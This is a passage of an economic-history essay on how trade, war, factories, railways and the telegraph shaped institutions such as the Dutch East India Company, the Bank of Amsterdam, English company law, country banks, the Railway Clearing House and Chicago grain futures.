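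England is the best check on the role of technology. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, sent ships round the Cape of Good Hope to buy many of the same spices as the Dutch. It financed them for years with separate subscriptions, and its seven voyages of 1609 to 1612 paid average dividends of 174 percent. In 1613 it asked shareholders to commit money for eight years, but its capital became permanent only in 1657, 45 years after the Dutch company's. So trade with Asia did not strictly require permanent capital. The Dutch needed it for their forts and warships. They complained that the English benefited from this military spending without paying for it.

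### The Amsterdam share market

Investors could trade VOC shares from the start because the first page of the subscription book explained how to transfer them. Shares existed only as entries in the company's ledgers. To transfer them, buyer and seller went together to the East India House, where two directors approved the transfer and a bookkeeper recorded it, for fees totalling 2.80 guilders (Petram 2011, *The World's First Stock Exchange*). Trading began as soon as subscriptions closed in August 1602, partly because some subscribers could not pay their later instalments. Investors had a much stronger reason to trade once the company cancelled its liquidation.

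By 1607 share traders were also using forward contracts, in which two people fix a price now for a sale at a later date. For example, a buyer might agree to pay 150 percent of face value in a year's time for a share of 3,000 guilders, or 4,500 guilders. If the price had risen to 170 percent by then, the seller could either deliver the share or pay the buyer the difference of 600 guilders. Amsterdam's grain merchants had already been using this technique since the middle of the sixteenth century.

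Forwards let people sell shares they did not own, hoping to buy them more cheaply before delivery. Le Maire led a group that did this from June 1609 and, according to the company's directors, spread bad rumours to push the price down. The price rose instead after the company announced its first dividend, and the group lost an estimated 45,000 guilders. On 27 February 1610 the States General banned sales of shares that the seller did not own. Traders mostly ignored the ban, although it meant that courts would not enforce such contracts. They relied instead on reputation and private custom, dealing only with wealthy people they knew and, from about the 1660s, trading in clubs whose members watched one another.

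It is hard to say when this trade became a stock exchange. Shares changed hands from 1602, at first on and around a bridge near the harbour, where commodity merchants already met and ships delivered the international mail. The city ordered an exchange building in 1607, modelled on Antwerp's, and opened it on 1 August 1611. Share traders got a place by one of the pillars at the back, among dealers in other goods. Petram thinks the market became the first stock exchange only in the second half of the century. He dates the decisive growth in activity to between 1630 and 1650, and finds no sign before 1660 of options, which give a right to buy or sell without an obligation. Gelderblom and Jonker (2004), in *Completing a Financial Revolution*, emphasise the market's early strength, and find that by 1609 it could dictate the terms on which governments borrowed.

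People traded financial claims long before Amsterdam had a share market. Venice combined its public debts into a single fund in 1262, and people could sell their shares in it. But the city often forced citizens to lend, and some sold only because they needed cash for the next forced loan. Other Italian cities copied the idea, though it did not spread to the rest of Europe. In Amsterdam, by contrast, investors had chosen to buy their shares, and the Dutch East India Company had a large permanent capital. London's share market grew quickly after 1688, when the Dutch ruler William III took the English throne. Petram suspects that Dutch experience helped, but acknowledges another historian's argument that the London market developed largely by itself.

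### What problems did the early banks solve?

Public banks were common in Europe from the fifteenth century, and Barcelona's dates from 1401. Their designs varied widely, but the survey *Early Public Banks* finds that they shared the goal of providing money that people could rely on and easily spend. The city of Amsterdam, for example, founded the Bank of Amsterdam in 1609. Many kinds of coin circulated in the Netherlands, and mints kept reducing their silver content, so a merchant who was owed 1,000 guilders could not be sure how much silver he would receive.

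The Bank of Amsterdam took in coins and credited their value to an account. According to *The Bank of Amsterdam and the Leap to Central Bank Money* (Quinn, 2007), transfers between accounts were quick and free, and the city also made people use the bank. It banned private cashiers, who had been handling merchants' payments, and required merchants to settle all but the smallest bills of exchange (written orders to pay, used in place of coins) at the bank. It guaranteed the quality of the coins customers withdrew and charged them a small fee.

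The Bank of Amsterdam was not quite a bank by the definition used earlier, because it was not set up to lend. It used pens, paper and silver to solve a payments problem caused by unreliable coins. Venice had opened a similar public bank in 1587, so the idea was not new either. Much later, the Bank of Amsterdam stopped promising to exchange every account balance for coin. Quinn and Roberds (2006) call it arguably the first true central bank for this reason, but say it got there "almost by accident".

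London's goldsmiths became private bankers in the middle decades of the seventeenth century. They already had vaults, so people left coin and plate with them for safekeeping. The goldsmiths gave receipts, which customers began to use as money, and lent out part of what they held. Depositors gained a safe and convenient way to pay, and borrowers gained a source of credit. But the goldsmiths' largest borrower was the crown, which left them exposed if it defaulted. In January 1672 Charles II stopped repaying most of what the crown owed, including over £1 million due to a handful of goldsmiths, and several of them eventually failed.

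Parliament created the Bank of England in 1694 to borrow money for William III's war with France. It offered a group of investors a charter if they lent the government £1.2 million at 8 percent interest, and they raised the sum in less than two weeks. The charter also let the bank take deposits and issue notes. Its founders used an existing institution, the joint-stock company, to build it. War finance explains the bank's timing better than trade does, because London's merchants had wanted a public bank for decades without getting one.

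### Did limits on rulers come first?

Some economists think that politics matters more than either trade or war, because people will not put money into a company or a bank if the ruler can seize it. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson made a well-known version of this argument in 2005. As Puga and Trefler summarise it, Atlantic trade enriched merchants, and where monarchs already faced significant limits before 1500, the merchants became strong enough to limit them further. The leading examples are the English Civil War and the revolution of 1688. Spain and Portugal also traded heavily across the Atlantic, but their monarchs controlled the trade more tightly, and no comparable change followed.

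The theory fits English banking fairly well. Lenders had no defence when the king stopped paying in 1672, but in 1694 they were lending on the security of taxes that Parliament had voted. The theory may also help explain why the English East India Company lagged behind the Dutch one, since investors had more reason to fear an English king than a republic where merchants held much of the power. Gelderblom and colleagues mention this explanation and add that the Dutch company was freer to choose its own contracts.

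But limits on rulers did not always protect investors. When the States General cancelled the Dutch company's liquidation, a government without a king overrode a written promise to shareholders because it wanted the company's forts and warships. And in Venice, merchants who had successfully limited the doge went on to shut out their competitors. Rossi is sceptical about England too. He accepts that people founded many more companies in the 1690s, with 137 joint-stock companies by 1695, but points out that many of them soon disappeared. (Parliament restricted new ones in the Bubble Act of 1720.)

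The theory also explains little about the form these institutions took. It may explain why investors in Amsterdam and London were willing to commit their money, but not why Amsterdam's bank was a city office that did not lend while London's was a company that lent to the government. Local needs and existing models explain those differences better.

### Ships, navigation and printing

Better ships and navigation made some of this trade possible. But Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, more than a century before the Dutch company acquired permanent capital. In the meantime, the Portuguese crown ran much of the trade itself, with its own ships and a monopoly on pepper. The state filled the role that investors later filled in Amsterdam, much as it did in Gerschenkron's account of Russian industry. Portugal's arrangement had serious faults, but it kept ships sailing to Asia for generations,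 so such voyages did not need a joint-stock company.

Printing mattered less than one might expect. Amsterdam's traders at first wrote forward contracts by hand, two copies to a sheet, and cut the copies apart through a row of letters so that a forged copy would not fit. They later switched to printed forms, which saved effort in a market that already existed. In London, John Houghton's newspaper began listing share prices in 1692, 35 years after the English East India Company's capital became permanent. Printed prices probably did help attract investors who lived far from the traders.

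Counting ledgers, bills of exchange and double-entry bookkeeping as technologies would make the claim true by definition, as O'Reilly's broad use of "mechanism" did. The Bank of Amsterdam, for example, would then owe its origin to technology because it consisted largely of a ledger.

Permanent capital came 114 years after da Gama's voyage but only 17 years after the first Dutch fleet left for Asia. The fleet's departure is the better starting point because Dutch investors had no Asian trade to finance before then. The 17 years largely reflect how long it took a war in Asia to use up the Dutch East India Company's money, not how long ocean-going ships took to produce a new institution.

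## Which institutions did the Industrial Revolution create and remove in Britain?

Britain's Industrial Revolution, the spread of factories, steam engines and machine spinning between about 1760 and 1840, created few coordination institutions while it was under way. The main one was the country bank, a small local bank outside London. English company law hardly changed until factories had been running for about seventy years, and most manufacturers raised money without it. Some old arrangements, such as duelling and the sale of army commissions, disappeared during the nineteenth century, though economists disagree about whether better technology was the cause.

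### The Bubble Act

In January 1720 the South Sea Company, which investors set up in 1711 to help the government with its finances, offered to take over government debt in exchange for its own shares. The government's creditors would accept only if they expected the shares to rise, so the directors engineered a bubble. As the excitement spread, promoters formed about 190 other companies without a charter in 1719 and 1720. *Three Centuries of Corporate Governance in the UK* (Turner 2024) explains that these companies drew money away from the South Sea scheme, and that Parliament passed the Bubble Act to outlaw them.

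Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, concludes that the Act was special-interest legislation with limited legal and economic effects. He found direct evidence in contemporary sources that the South Sea Company was involved in getting it passed. Turner adds that there was only one prosecution under it in the eighteenth century. Paul (2023), in her *Introduction* to a volume on the Act, finds Harris's argument persuasive for England and asks whether it also holds for Scotland and the empire. Many historians have instead treated the Act as a reaction against speculation that then crippled English business. The Insolvency Service's *History of Companies in the British isles*, a government manual, still blames it for holding back trade and industry until Parliament repealed it in 1825.

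The Bubble Act is an example of a rule that benefited only its sponsors. Even if it mattered little, English law could still have been an obstacle. Both before and after 1720, investors who wanted to form a corporation needed a royal charter or a private act of Parliament. Without one, their business had no legal existence separate from its members. In the early nineteenth century judges became more hostile to unchartered companies, and a solicitor could not assure clients that the courts would uphold the documents he drafted. Harris (2000), in *Industrializing English Law*, therefore asks why the legal framework changed so little from 1720 to 1844, while the economy was transformed and countries with much less developed economies were adopting more permissive laws.

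### How firms managed without company law

Most businesses were partnerships. Partners could set one up without anybody's permission, but each was liable for all of its debts, and the departure or death of one partner could end it.

Larger groups of investors used the trust. *How the Corporation Conquered John Bull* (Simpson 2002) describes how the Court of Chancery developed trusts for non-commercial purposes in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and how businesses began to use them in the eighteenth. Investors signed a deed of settlement that placed the company's property with trustees, let directors manage it, and allowed members to sell their shares if the trustees approved. This created an unincorporated company that did much of what a chartered one did.

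An unincorporated company could not protect its members from its creditors. Its deed might say that nobody had to pay more than the value of their shares, but that bound only the members. If the company owed £50,000 and had only £30,000, a creditor could pursue one rich shareholder for the missing £20,000 and leave him to recover what he could from the others.

This does not seem to have stopped people from investing. Turner cites a database of companies formed between 1720 and 1825. The unincorporated companies that recorded their first shareholders had 170 on average, and the incorporated ones had 134. Only some companies' records survive, so both averages may be too high, but they suggest that companies formed by deed of settlement could raise money from about as many people as chartered companies could.

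Harris treats transport and insurance as distinct paths. A canal had to cross the land of many owners, and only Parliament could compel those who refused to sell. Canal promoters therefore needed a private act anyway and could get incorporation with it. Many of the more than 150 companies that Parliament incorporated between 1720 and 1825 were canal companies, with a rush of these in the early 1790s. Insurers needed little land or machinery, so they had less reason to go to Parliament. Two obtained charters in 1720, but others operated without one. The government refused a charter to the Equitable, a life insurer, in 1761, and its founders opened for business the next year under a deed of settlement.

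Manufacturers financed their businesses mostly with their own savings, loans from family and friends, and reinvested profits. *Financial institutions and the British Industrial Revolution* (Hodgson, 2021) calls this the conventional wisdom and does not reject it, but points to records of mortgages and bank loans that complicate it.

### Registration and limited liability

Company law began to change during a stock-market boom. Promoters floated 624 companies in 1824 and 1825, many of doubtful legality. Parliament received 438 requests for corporate status and passed 286 acts granting it. In 1825 it also repealed the Bubble Act. Harris (1997), in *Political economy, interest groups, legal institutions*, argues that explaining the repeal requires looking at interest groups and the attitudes of judges as well as concern for the public benefit.

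Repeal lifted a ban but did not give unchartered companies a legal identity. Parliament did that in 1844 with a general incorporation law, which let anyone who met set conditions form a company without a special grant from the state. According to Harris, nobody in England had been able to do this for at least 500 years. Shareholders remained liable for all the company's debts until Parliament allowed limited liability in 1855. Parliament extended limited liability to every industry in 1862.

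Counting from 1775, when Matthew Boulton and James Watt formed their steam-engine partnership, Britain took 69 years to introduce company registration and 80 to introduce limited liability. These figures measure institutional lag only if steam engines needed companies, which many economic historians would deny.

It is also unclear whether industry was behind the final step. *The Mid-Victorian Reform of Britain's Company Laws and the Moral Economy* (2020) traces the campaign of the 1850s to the Law Amendment Society, a group of legal reformers, and finds that the interests of working people and ideas of fairness were central to its case. The theory of induced institutional change predicts that manufacturers would have led the campaign, seeking the right to raise capital they could not otherwise get.

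### Was the delay costly?

Some historians think the law changed late because few factories needed it to change. Early mills and workshops were cheap to set up. Hodgson quotes an estimate that about four months' wages were enough to start a firm, and even Boulton and Watt began with only £3,370. The economic historian John Habakkuk argued in 1962 that if industry had badly needed long-term finance, existing institutions would have adapted or new ones would have arisen.

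Hodgson replies that Habakkuk confused need with demand. A manufacturer who needs money but has nothing to pledge as security adds nothing to the demand for loans, however good his machine is. Even one who has property may be unable to pledge it. Family settlements restricted the sale of much English land, and mortgage law developed slowly. So an institution may have been absent even though people would have gained from it.

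His best example is Boulton and Watt, who needed more capital than their small starting sum suggests. In their early years they left others to manufacture most of their engines, mainly because they could not afford a works of their own. Boulton put in nearly his whole fortune, including £25,000 from his wife, and mortgaged his father's property. When his bankers failed him, he turned to clients and friends. The firm came close to collapse more than once, and it did not concentrate on making engines for sale until 1795.

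British growth figures are consistent with Hodgson's view. Output per person grew by about 0.2 percent a year between 1760 and 1820, and by 1.1 percent a year over the next fifty years. But wars, a legal ceiling of 5 percent on interest rates and the small size of the new industries could also explain the slow start. Hodgson says there is not enough data to test the idea.

Companies multiplied once the law allowed it. Around 720 were known to the London market before 1844, and investors registered an average of 445 a year in the 14 years after 1855. But the average rose to 3,661 a year in the 1890s. If a great many factory owners had been waiting for limited liability, one would expect more registrations in the 1850s and 1860s.

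Guinnane, Harris and colleagues (2007) argue in *Putting the Corporation in its Place* that the slow start happened partly because neither available form suited small firms well. Suppose two brothers and a friend own a mill. In a partnership, the friend could demand his money at a bad moment and force the others to sell the machinery. In a corporation he could not, but the brothers could outvote him, pay themselves generous salaries and never declare a dividend, and nobody would want to buy his shares. A private limited company combines limited liability with internal rules that the owners largely write themselves. Guinnane and colleagues found that most firms in Britain, the United States, France and Germany preferred it to the ordinary corporation once they had the option. Where it came late, firms kept using partnerships for longer.

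The delay in allowing general incorporation is hard to judge. Small manufacturers did not need the kind of company that reformers proposed, but many would have used a kind that nobody was proposing. In Britain they got it by accident, because the lawmakers of 1844 to 1862 were thinking of large companies that raised money from the public and did not anticipate that small groups of owners would register too. By 1907 there were 41,651 registered companies, and Turner estimates that about 85 percent of them did not trade on a stock market. Parliament passed an act that year to regulate them. A forecaster in 1844 could have correctly predicted that general incorporation would become important and still have misjudged who would use it.

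Factories spread using partnerships, trusts and family money, so a new technology does not always need the joint-stock company. Whether industry worked badly without the company remains an open question. Scotland offers a possible comparison, because its common law recognised companies with transferable shares and a separate legal personality throughout the period. But Scotland also differed from England in its banks and wealth, so simply comparing growth rates would not isolate the effect of company law.

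### Country banks

Banks changed much faster than company law. *Public Monies and the Development of English Banking* (Pressnell, 1953) puts the number of country banks in England and Wales at a "bare handful" in 1750, about 120 in 1784, some 300 in the early 1790s, almost 400 in 1801 and nearly 800 at the 1810 peak. Other counts are lower. Hodgson gives a peak of 707 in 1812, and *How does finance generate growth?* (Brunt and Cannon) gives around 650 in 1815. The totals depend partly on what counts as a bank, since many people who called themselves bankers worked mainly in some other trade.

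Pressnell describes country banking as more a specialisation in existing techniques than an innovation. Some bankers were manufacturers who needed a local means of payment, and some were lawyers who placed their clients' money. Most had started by sending money between the provinces and London for other people.

Tax collection helped to fund the new banks. The government paid the receivers of the land tax poorly but let them keep the proceeds for months and earn interest. In 1780 their permanent balances came to more than £650,000. Joseph Berwick, a draper in Worcester, was the county's receiver for several years before he formally opened a bank in 1781, and at least 12 other receivers of the time were already bankers or became bankers within a dozen years. The customs and excise services, which employed salaried officials and insisted on prompt payment, probably produced no bankers in this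 way.

The law kept country banks small. From 1708 to 1826 no English bank could have more than six partners except the Bank of England, which defended this privilege. Country banks overcame some of the disadvantages of being small through agents in London, who moved spare money from farming counties to industrial ones.

Some banks may have helped finance the new technology, although the usual view is that they lent for a few months at a time to cover wages and stock. *Rediscovering Risk*, Liam Brunt's 2006 study, compares some of them to modern venture capital firms, which put money into risky new businesses and expect some to fail. His main case is Praed & Co. of Truro, which was heavily involved in financing Watt's steam engines for Cornish copper mines from 1775 to 1800. An early engine cost about £2,000, but coal was so expensive in Cornwall that the engine could save about that much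 in fuel each year. Brunt suggests that banks' bankruptcies are easier to understand as the normal result of risky investments. Praed is well documented, but there is little evidence that many other banks behaved like it.

Brunt and Cannon found that counties with more banks per person had interest rates closer to London's, and that lower rates led to more investment in steam engines. If high rates had simply attracted banks, the counties with the most banks should have had the rates furthest from London's. Brunt and Cannon had no records of local interest rates, so they inferred them from the price of wheat. Farmers harvest wheat once a year, and a merchant will store it only if the price rises enough to cover his costs and match what his money could earn elsewhere. If the price in a county rises at an annual rate of 10 percent and storage and spoilage cost 4 percent, the local interest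 rate is about 6 percent.

Wei (2024), in *Banking and Innovation*, found a similar effect on patents in 595 districts between 1750 and 1825. Where banking access was one standard deviation higher, patenting over the next five years was about 16 percent of a standard deviation higher, a modest effect. But Wei also notes that bankers refused to lend Richard Arkwright enough to build the first model of his water-powered spinning frame, and that another study found no link between the number of country banks in 1796 and later textile employment. On balance, the banks probably helped new machines spread, so some of the causation here ran from the institution to the technology.

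### The panic of 1825

Country banks also spread financial trouble. In the early 1820s London investors bought large amounts of Latin American government bonds, including some from Poyais, a country that did not exist. Confidence collapsed in the autumn of 1825, and on 12 December the London bank Pole, Thornton & Co. stopped payment. By the end of that week, four major London banks that had acted as agents for 65 country banks had failed. More than a tenth of England's country banks went bankrupt.

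People outside London used country banks' notes as money, so a bank failure destroyed part of a town's cash. Olmstead-Rumsey (2019), in *Country Banks and the Panic of 1825*, compared towns by whether their banks' London agents had failed. Those agents' failures had little to do with local business. She estimates that each bank failure caused about 2.3 more firms to go bankrupt, and that bank failures explain about 27 percent of the rise in bankruptcies. Olmstead Rumsey and Ravalli (2026), in *Country banks and the Panic of 1825*, again find a substantial effect using districts instead of towns.

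In 1826, after 118 years, Parliament lifted the ban on large joint-stock banks outside London. The Bank of England opened branches in seven cities, and Parliament ordered the withdrawal of private notes worth less than £5. By 1844, investors had founded 138 joint-stock banks in England and Wales, according to Newton's *The development of nineteenth century banking*. The new banks gradually absorbed or outcompeted the country banks, though deposits, loans and payments continued much as before. A change in the law caused this displacement. The technology that people wanted to finance had been in use for half a century, and Scotland already had joint-stock banks to copy, but a crisis in 1825 made the Bank of England's privilege harder to defend.

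### Did better measurement make old institutions unnecessary?

The economist Douglas Allen argues in *The Institutional Revolution* (2011) that the Industrial Revolution removed institutions that had existed because work was hard to judge. Before about 1800, if a captain arrived late or lost a battle, his superiors could not easily tell whether he was lazy, incompetent or unlucky with the wind. They could not pay people by results, so they used arrangements that look corrupt or absurd today.

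One way to make officials serve well was to fill important posts with people who had a lot to lose. Army officers bought their commissions and could sell them when they retired, but officers dismissed in disgrace lost the money. Aristocrats depended on their reputation for honour, and a man who refused a duel could lose his place in society. Allen calls such stakes "hostage capital". Another way was to punish failure harshly. The navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost at the Battle of Minorca in 1756.

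On this account, accurate clocks, standard measures and machines that depended less on the weather made it easier to see who had done a job well. The state could then hire people on merit and pay them salaries. Koyama (2012), in his review of *The Institutional Revolution*, lists the sale of army commissions and of the right to collect taxes among the arrangements that disappeared. Examinations replaced the sale of public offices, libel courts replaced duels, and lighthouses passed from private to public management. This is a version of Coase's argument that people organise work differently when checking it becomes easier.

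In *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement*, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (2013) admires Allen's book but rejects its main argument. She objects that Allen "does not measure the measurement": he shows that better measurement could have ended these arrangements, but not how much it improved or how large the effects were. She also denies that it could explain modern prosperity, because the government was small compared with the private economy. Her counterexample is Chicago, which was extremely corrupt in the late nineteenth century and still grew faster than any other city in the world. And she asks why the samurai did not make Japan rich if a trustworthy aristocracy made Britain rich.

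Much of this concerns economic growth, and Allen could be wrong about growth but right about why duels and purchased commissions ended. But McCloskey also doubts that measuring individual work has become easier, because a large modern company may find it harder to tell what each employee contributes. A review published by the Independent Institute adds that Allen assumes a salaried civil service is more efficient and less political than one whose members bought their posts or got them through patrons.

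The land tax receivers who became bankers are a useful test of Allen's explanation. Like the officials he describes, they were poorly paid and ran their offices for private profit. But the excise service had salaried staff and prompt payment before 1700, so the government knew how to run such a service long before the improvements he emphasises. An official inquiry measured the receivers' balances in 1780, yet serious reform began only around 1822. Allen could answer that excise work was easier to check. Even so, vested interests appear to have kept the old system going for about forty years after the government could see what it cost. The purchase of army commissions lasted until 1871, when the government ended it against resistance in the House of Lords and had to compensate the officers who held commissions.

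## What did railways and the telegraph create, and how quickly?

Railways and the telegraph led to many more new coordination institutions than factories did. Between 1841 and 1887, companies, exchanges and governments created a clearing house for railway fares, a new kind of salaried management, futures markets, an international telegraph treaty, standard time and a federal regulator of railway rates. Historians can usually name the event or complaint that prompted each one. This makes the period the best support for the claim that AI will need new institutions. But the builders often copied an older form, and some institutions arrived decades after the first trains.

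| Institution | Technology in commercial use | Institution starts | Builder | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway Clearing House, Britain | Railways between cities, 1830 | 1842 | Railway companies | Customers wanted one booking for a journey over several lines |
| Salaried railway managers, US | Railways, 1830 | 1841 | One railway company | A fatal collision |
| Grain futures, Chicago | Railway and telegraph in Chicago, 1848 | 1865 | A merchants' exchange | Traders had trouble settling earlier contracts |
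| Cotton futures exchange, New York | Transatlantic cable, 1866 | 1870 | Cotton merchants | News crossed the ocean faster than cotton |
| International Telegraph Union | Telegraph on British railways, 1840 | 1865 | Twenty European states | Messages stopped at borders |
| Standard time, US | Railways, 1830 | 1883 | Railway companies | About 50 conflicting railway times, and fear of legislation |
| Interstate Commerce Commission, US | Railways, 1830 | 1887 | Congress | A court ruling against state regulation |

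### The Railway Clearing House

Many separate companies owned Britain's early railways. Passengers crossing from one company's line to another's had to buy a second ticket at the junction, and merchants lost goods and time when workers moved cargo between the companies' wagons. Railway Wonders of the World, a 1930s magazine, recounts how travellers and merchants pressed the companies to let them book the whole journey at once.

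Under through booking, the company that sold a ticket held money that belonged partly to other companies. Suppose a passenger pays company A 40 shillings to travel 200 miles, 110 on A's line, 60 on B's and 30 on C's. Companies usually divided receipts by mileage, so A keeps 22 shillings and owes B 12 and C 6. B and C also sell tickets for journeys over A's line, so someone has to work out what each company owes the others.

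If *n* railways settle in pairs, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 accounts, because each railway has an account with every other and each account serves two companies. If they settle through a clearing house, they need only *n*, so the saving grows much faster than the network. Settling in pairs, the nine founding members would have needed 36 accounts, and the 120 companies that operated before the First World War would have needed 7,140. These are upper limits, since a Cornish line and one in the north of Scotland might share hardly any traffic. The clearing house still had paperwork to do, and at one time it employed more than 2,500 clerks, according to Bagwell (1968), a history based on official records.

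The Railway Clearing House opened near London's Euston station on 2 January 1842. The London and Birmingham Railway owned the premises and paid the start-up costs. Its line joined London to the railways of the Midlands and the north, so it probably had more to gain from through traffic than anyone else, as we would expect of a founder under Ruttan and Hayami's condition. The clearing house netted payments between railway companies, a method London's bankers had used for cheques at their own clearing house since the 1770s.

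The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first steam line between two cities, had opened more than 11 years earlier, in September 1830. But the companies had little to clear until their tracks met. London had no continuous rail connection to Liverpool and Manchester until September 1838, and the wait from then was a little over three years.

Railways worked less well without the clearing house, but they did not strictly require it. The Liverpool and Manchester at first saw no need to join, and at the end of 1850 the members still had only 55.8 percent of Britain's railway mileage. The Great Western and the companies south of London were not members.

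Once the companies had a neutral place to meet, they also used it to agree on standards. Bagwell credits the clearing house with a common classification of goods and with standard signalling and telegraph codes. On 22 September 1847 it recommended that all British railways use Greenwich time. It could make a recommendation compulsory only by unanimous vote, and it had no legal footing until 1850, when an act of Parliament made it easier to collect members' debts.

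The state nationalised the main railways in 1948. Because they now had a single owner, they no longer needed to settle accounts with each other, much as General Motors no longer needed a contract with Fisher Body after buying it. The clearing house lost its legal existence in 1955 and closed in 1963, for reasons that had little to do with new technology.

### Chandler and the salaried manager

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railways also changed how companies worked internally. American Heritage's *master business historians* repeats his observation that as late as 1840 the United States had no middle managers (managers who supervise other managers). Owners ran their own businesses with the help of a clerk or a foreman.

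Chandler's account begins with the Western Railroad, which ran across Massachusetts towards Albany on a single track. On 5 October 1841 two of its passenger trains collided head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring 17 other people. No telegraph line yet existed to warn either driver. After the public outcry, the company divided the line into three sections and gave each its own managers for trains, track and locomotives, who reported to a headquarters in Springfield. Chandler considered this the first carefully defined management structure in an American business.

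Daniel McCallum, who ran the Erie Railroad in the 1850s, observed that a superintendent could attend to everything personally on a 50-mile line but not on a 500-mile one. He drew up a formal chain of command and had his staff report the position of trains by telegraph. By 1880, according to the University of Groningen's *Managing Big Business*, the Erie, the Baltimore & Ohio and the Pennsylvania had settled on separate departments for finance, operations and traffic.

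Chandler extended the argument to manufacturing. Railways and the telegraph let factories buy and sell across a continent, but large plants had low costs per unit only if they ran steadily. For example, if a refinery costs $1,000 a day to keep open regardless of output, that adds $1 to the cost of each barrel at 1,000 barrels a day and $4 at 250. To keep the flow steady, companies bought their suppliers, set up their own sales offices and hired managers to coordinate them. According to Willamette University's *Chandler's Explanation of the Development of the Modern Business Organization*, the managers of a few companies came to make decisions that thousands of small firms had made before.

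Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin (2002), in *Beyond Markets and Hierarchies*, admire Chandler's work but call it largely descriptive. He saw that big integrated companies came to dominate industries with economies of scale and concluded that management coordinated better than markets did, but he had no theory that could distinguish this from other explanations, such as barriers that kept rivals out. They also object that he treated the big company as the end point of development. In the 1980s and 1990s, smaller, specialised firms outperformed many such companies, often by relying on long-term relationships with suppliers that resembled the way merchants had traded before the railways.

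They place ways of coordinating on a scale from one-off market deals to command, with lasting relationships between independent firms in the middle. Businesses try things until something works adequately and then stop looking, so several solutions exist side by side at any time. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, stays closer to Chandler but reaches a similar conclusion. He sees the big integrated company as a temporary episode in a much longer process of specialisation.

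There are also doubts about whether the railways were the first to develop new management practices. Lamoreaux and colleagues describe how, around the time the railways arrived, the large textile mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, kept accounts of labour costs and used them to judge both workers and supervisors. *Getting it right the first time* uses the history of anthracite coal to argue that Chandler's theory holds if one revises its account of the order in which management practices appeared.

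Railways seem to have spread the management hierarchy, though perhaps they did not invent it. It is harder to forecast whether a new technology will move work into companies or out of them. Transport and communication became steadily cheaper from the 1840s to the 1990s, but companies first took over work from the market and later returned much of it. Coase's account of the firm allows for both shifts.

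### How Chicago got futures

In 1848 Chicago gained a canal to the Illinois River, a telegraph connection, its first railway and the Chicago Board of Trade. Hagstrom's *Futures Past* (1997) describes the Board as a nonprofit grain marketplace founded by 82 merchants. They founded it on 3 April, months before the city's first train ran, so the railway cannot have triggered its creation. According to *Financial History* (2018), the Board was mostly a place to discuss business in its first decade, and shopkeepers were as prominent as grain merchants among its first directors.

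The railways changed what grain merchants needed. Farmers had shipped wheat in sacks marked with the farm's name, which the final buyer could use to judge quality. As volumes grew, merchants began to pour the wheat into railway cars and grain elevators (tall storage buildings with machinery for lifting grain). This was much cheaper, but it mixed wheat from different farms.

In the 1850s the Board responded by sorting wheat into three categories and measuring it by weight. Lamoreaux and colleagues explain that this made matters worse, because a farmer who cleaned his wheat now got the same price as one who did not, and anybody could earn more by mixing in cheap grain or rubbish. The average price of the region's wheat fell. After the financial panic of 1857 the Board introduced finer grades, including "rejected", and hired inspectors who could enter the elevators. In February 1859 Illinois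 gave it a charter that made the inspectors' decisions binding on members. The merchants had built a private inspection service with state backing, much like the cheese board in the earlier example, except that these founders found it worth their while.

Graded wheat made futures contracts possible. Merchants had long used "to-arrive" contracts, which were forward contracts for grain, but each one was different and therefore hard to resell, and a trader who was owed money might struggle to find the person who owed it. A futures contract has the same quantity, grade and delivery terms for everyone, and both sides put down a deposit, called margin, against their losses. Someone who has sold 5,000 bushels for May at $1.00 a bushel can later buy 5,000 bushels for May at 90 cents. The two contracts cancel, and he keeps $500 without handling any wheat.

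Financial History dates the Board's first futures to May 1865. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, dates the formal rules on margin and delivery to 13 October 1865 in its chronology. The chronology adds that the CFTC's annual reports used to date the start of futures trading to 1859, while the Board later preferred 1877, when it began publishing futures prices regularly. The wait after 1848 was therefore 11, 17 or 29 years, depending on which feature one thinks is essential. If a futures market must have a clearing house that guarantees every trade, the date is later still, because the CFTC dates Chicago's first, voluntary clearing organisation to 1883 and Financial History finds a complete one only in 1925.

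Traders took to the contracts quickly. The Board said in the 1870s that traders settled more than 90 percent of them by offsetting trades. From 1884 to 1889 Americans traded an average of 24 billion bushels of grain futures a year, about eight times the grain that farmers marketed. Many farmers thought speculators were pushing prices down, and over 40 years from the 1880s members of Congress introduced around 200 bills to tax, restrict or ban the trade. People who lost from futures trading, or believed they did, organised only after it was established.

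None of this strictly required steam or electricity. Merchants in Osaka traded standardised rice contracts at the Dojima market from 1730, with the Japanese government's approval, though historians disagree about how closely it resembled a modern futures market. Amsterdam's grain merchants had used forwards even earlier. In Chicago, the railway and the grain elevator added an enormous volume of mixed grain that somebody had to grade.

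### The Atlantic cable and the price of cotton

*Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender 2018) provides the best measurement of how the telegraph affected markets. Before 1866, news between Britain and New York travelled by steamship, so a New York merchant buying cotton to sell in Liverpool had to guess the price there from a report about ten days old. If British mills suddenly wanted more cotton, New York merchants did not yet know and shipped too little.

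On 28 July 1866 a telegraph cable began to carry messages under the Atlantic, on the fifth attempt in almost ten years. Earlier cables had snapped or failed, few people expected this one to work, and the weather determined how fast the ship could lay it. Merchants therefore could not have prepared for the date, so a sudden change in the market afterwards is probably due to the cable.

Steinwender collected daily figures from newspapers in both ports for the year before and the year after, 604 working days in all. She compared prices for one grade of cotton, "middling American", which both markets defined the same way.

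| | Before the cable | After the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Age of news, in working days | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Exports, bales per day | 460 | 632 |

The average gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool fell by 35 percent, and its variance fell by 93 percent. Steinwender estimates the gain to the economy at 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of the gain came from the lower variance, because merchants now shipped cotton from New York in the weeks when Liverpool buyers wanted it.

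Her data began only three months after the American Civil War ended, when the cotton trade was still recovering, so she controlled for freight costs and the supply of cotton reaching New York. The results held. About a third of the fall in variance disappears when she leaves out four weeks in May 1866, when the threat of war in Europe stopped exports. She also checked what happened when news was delayed. Before the cable, the gap was more erratic when bad weather held up the mail ships, and afterwards it was more erratic when the line broke down. It is hard to think of another cause that would follow both the weather and the cable's breakdowns.

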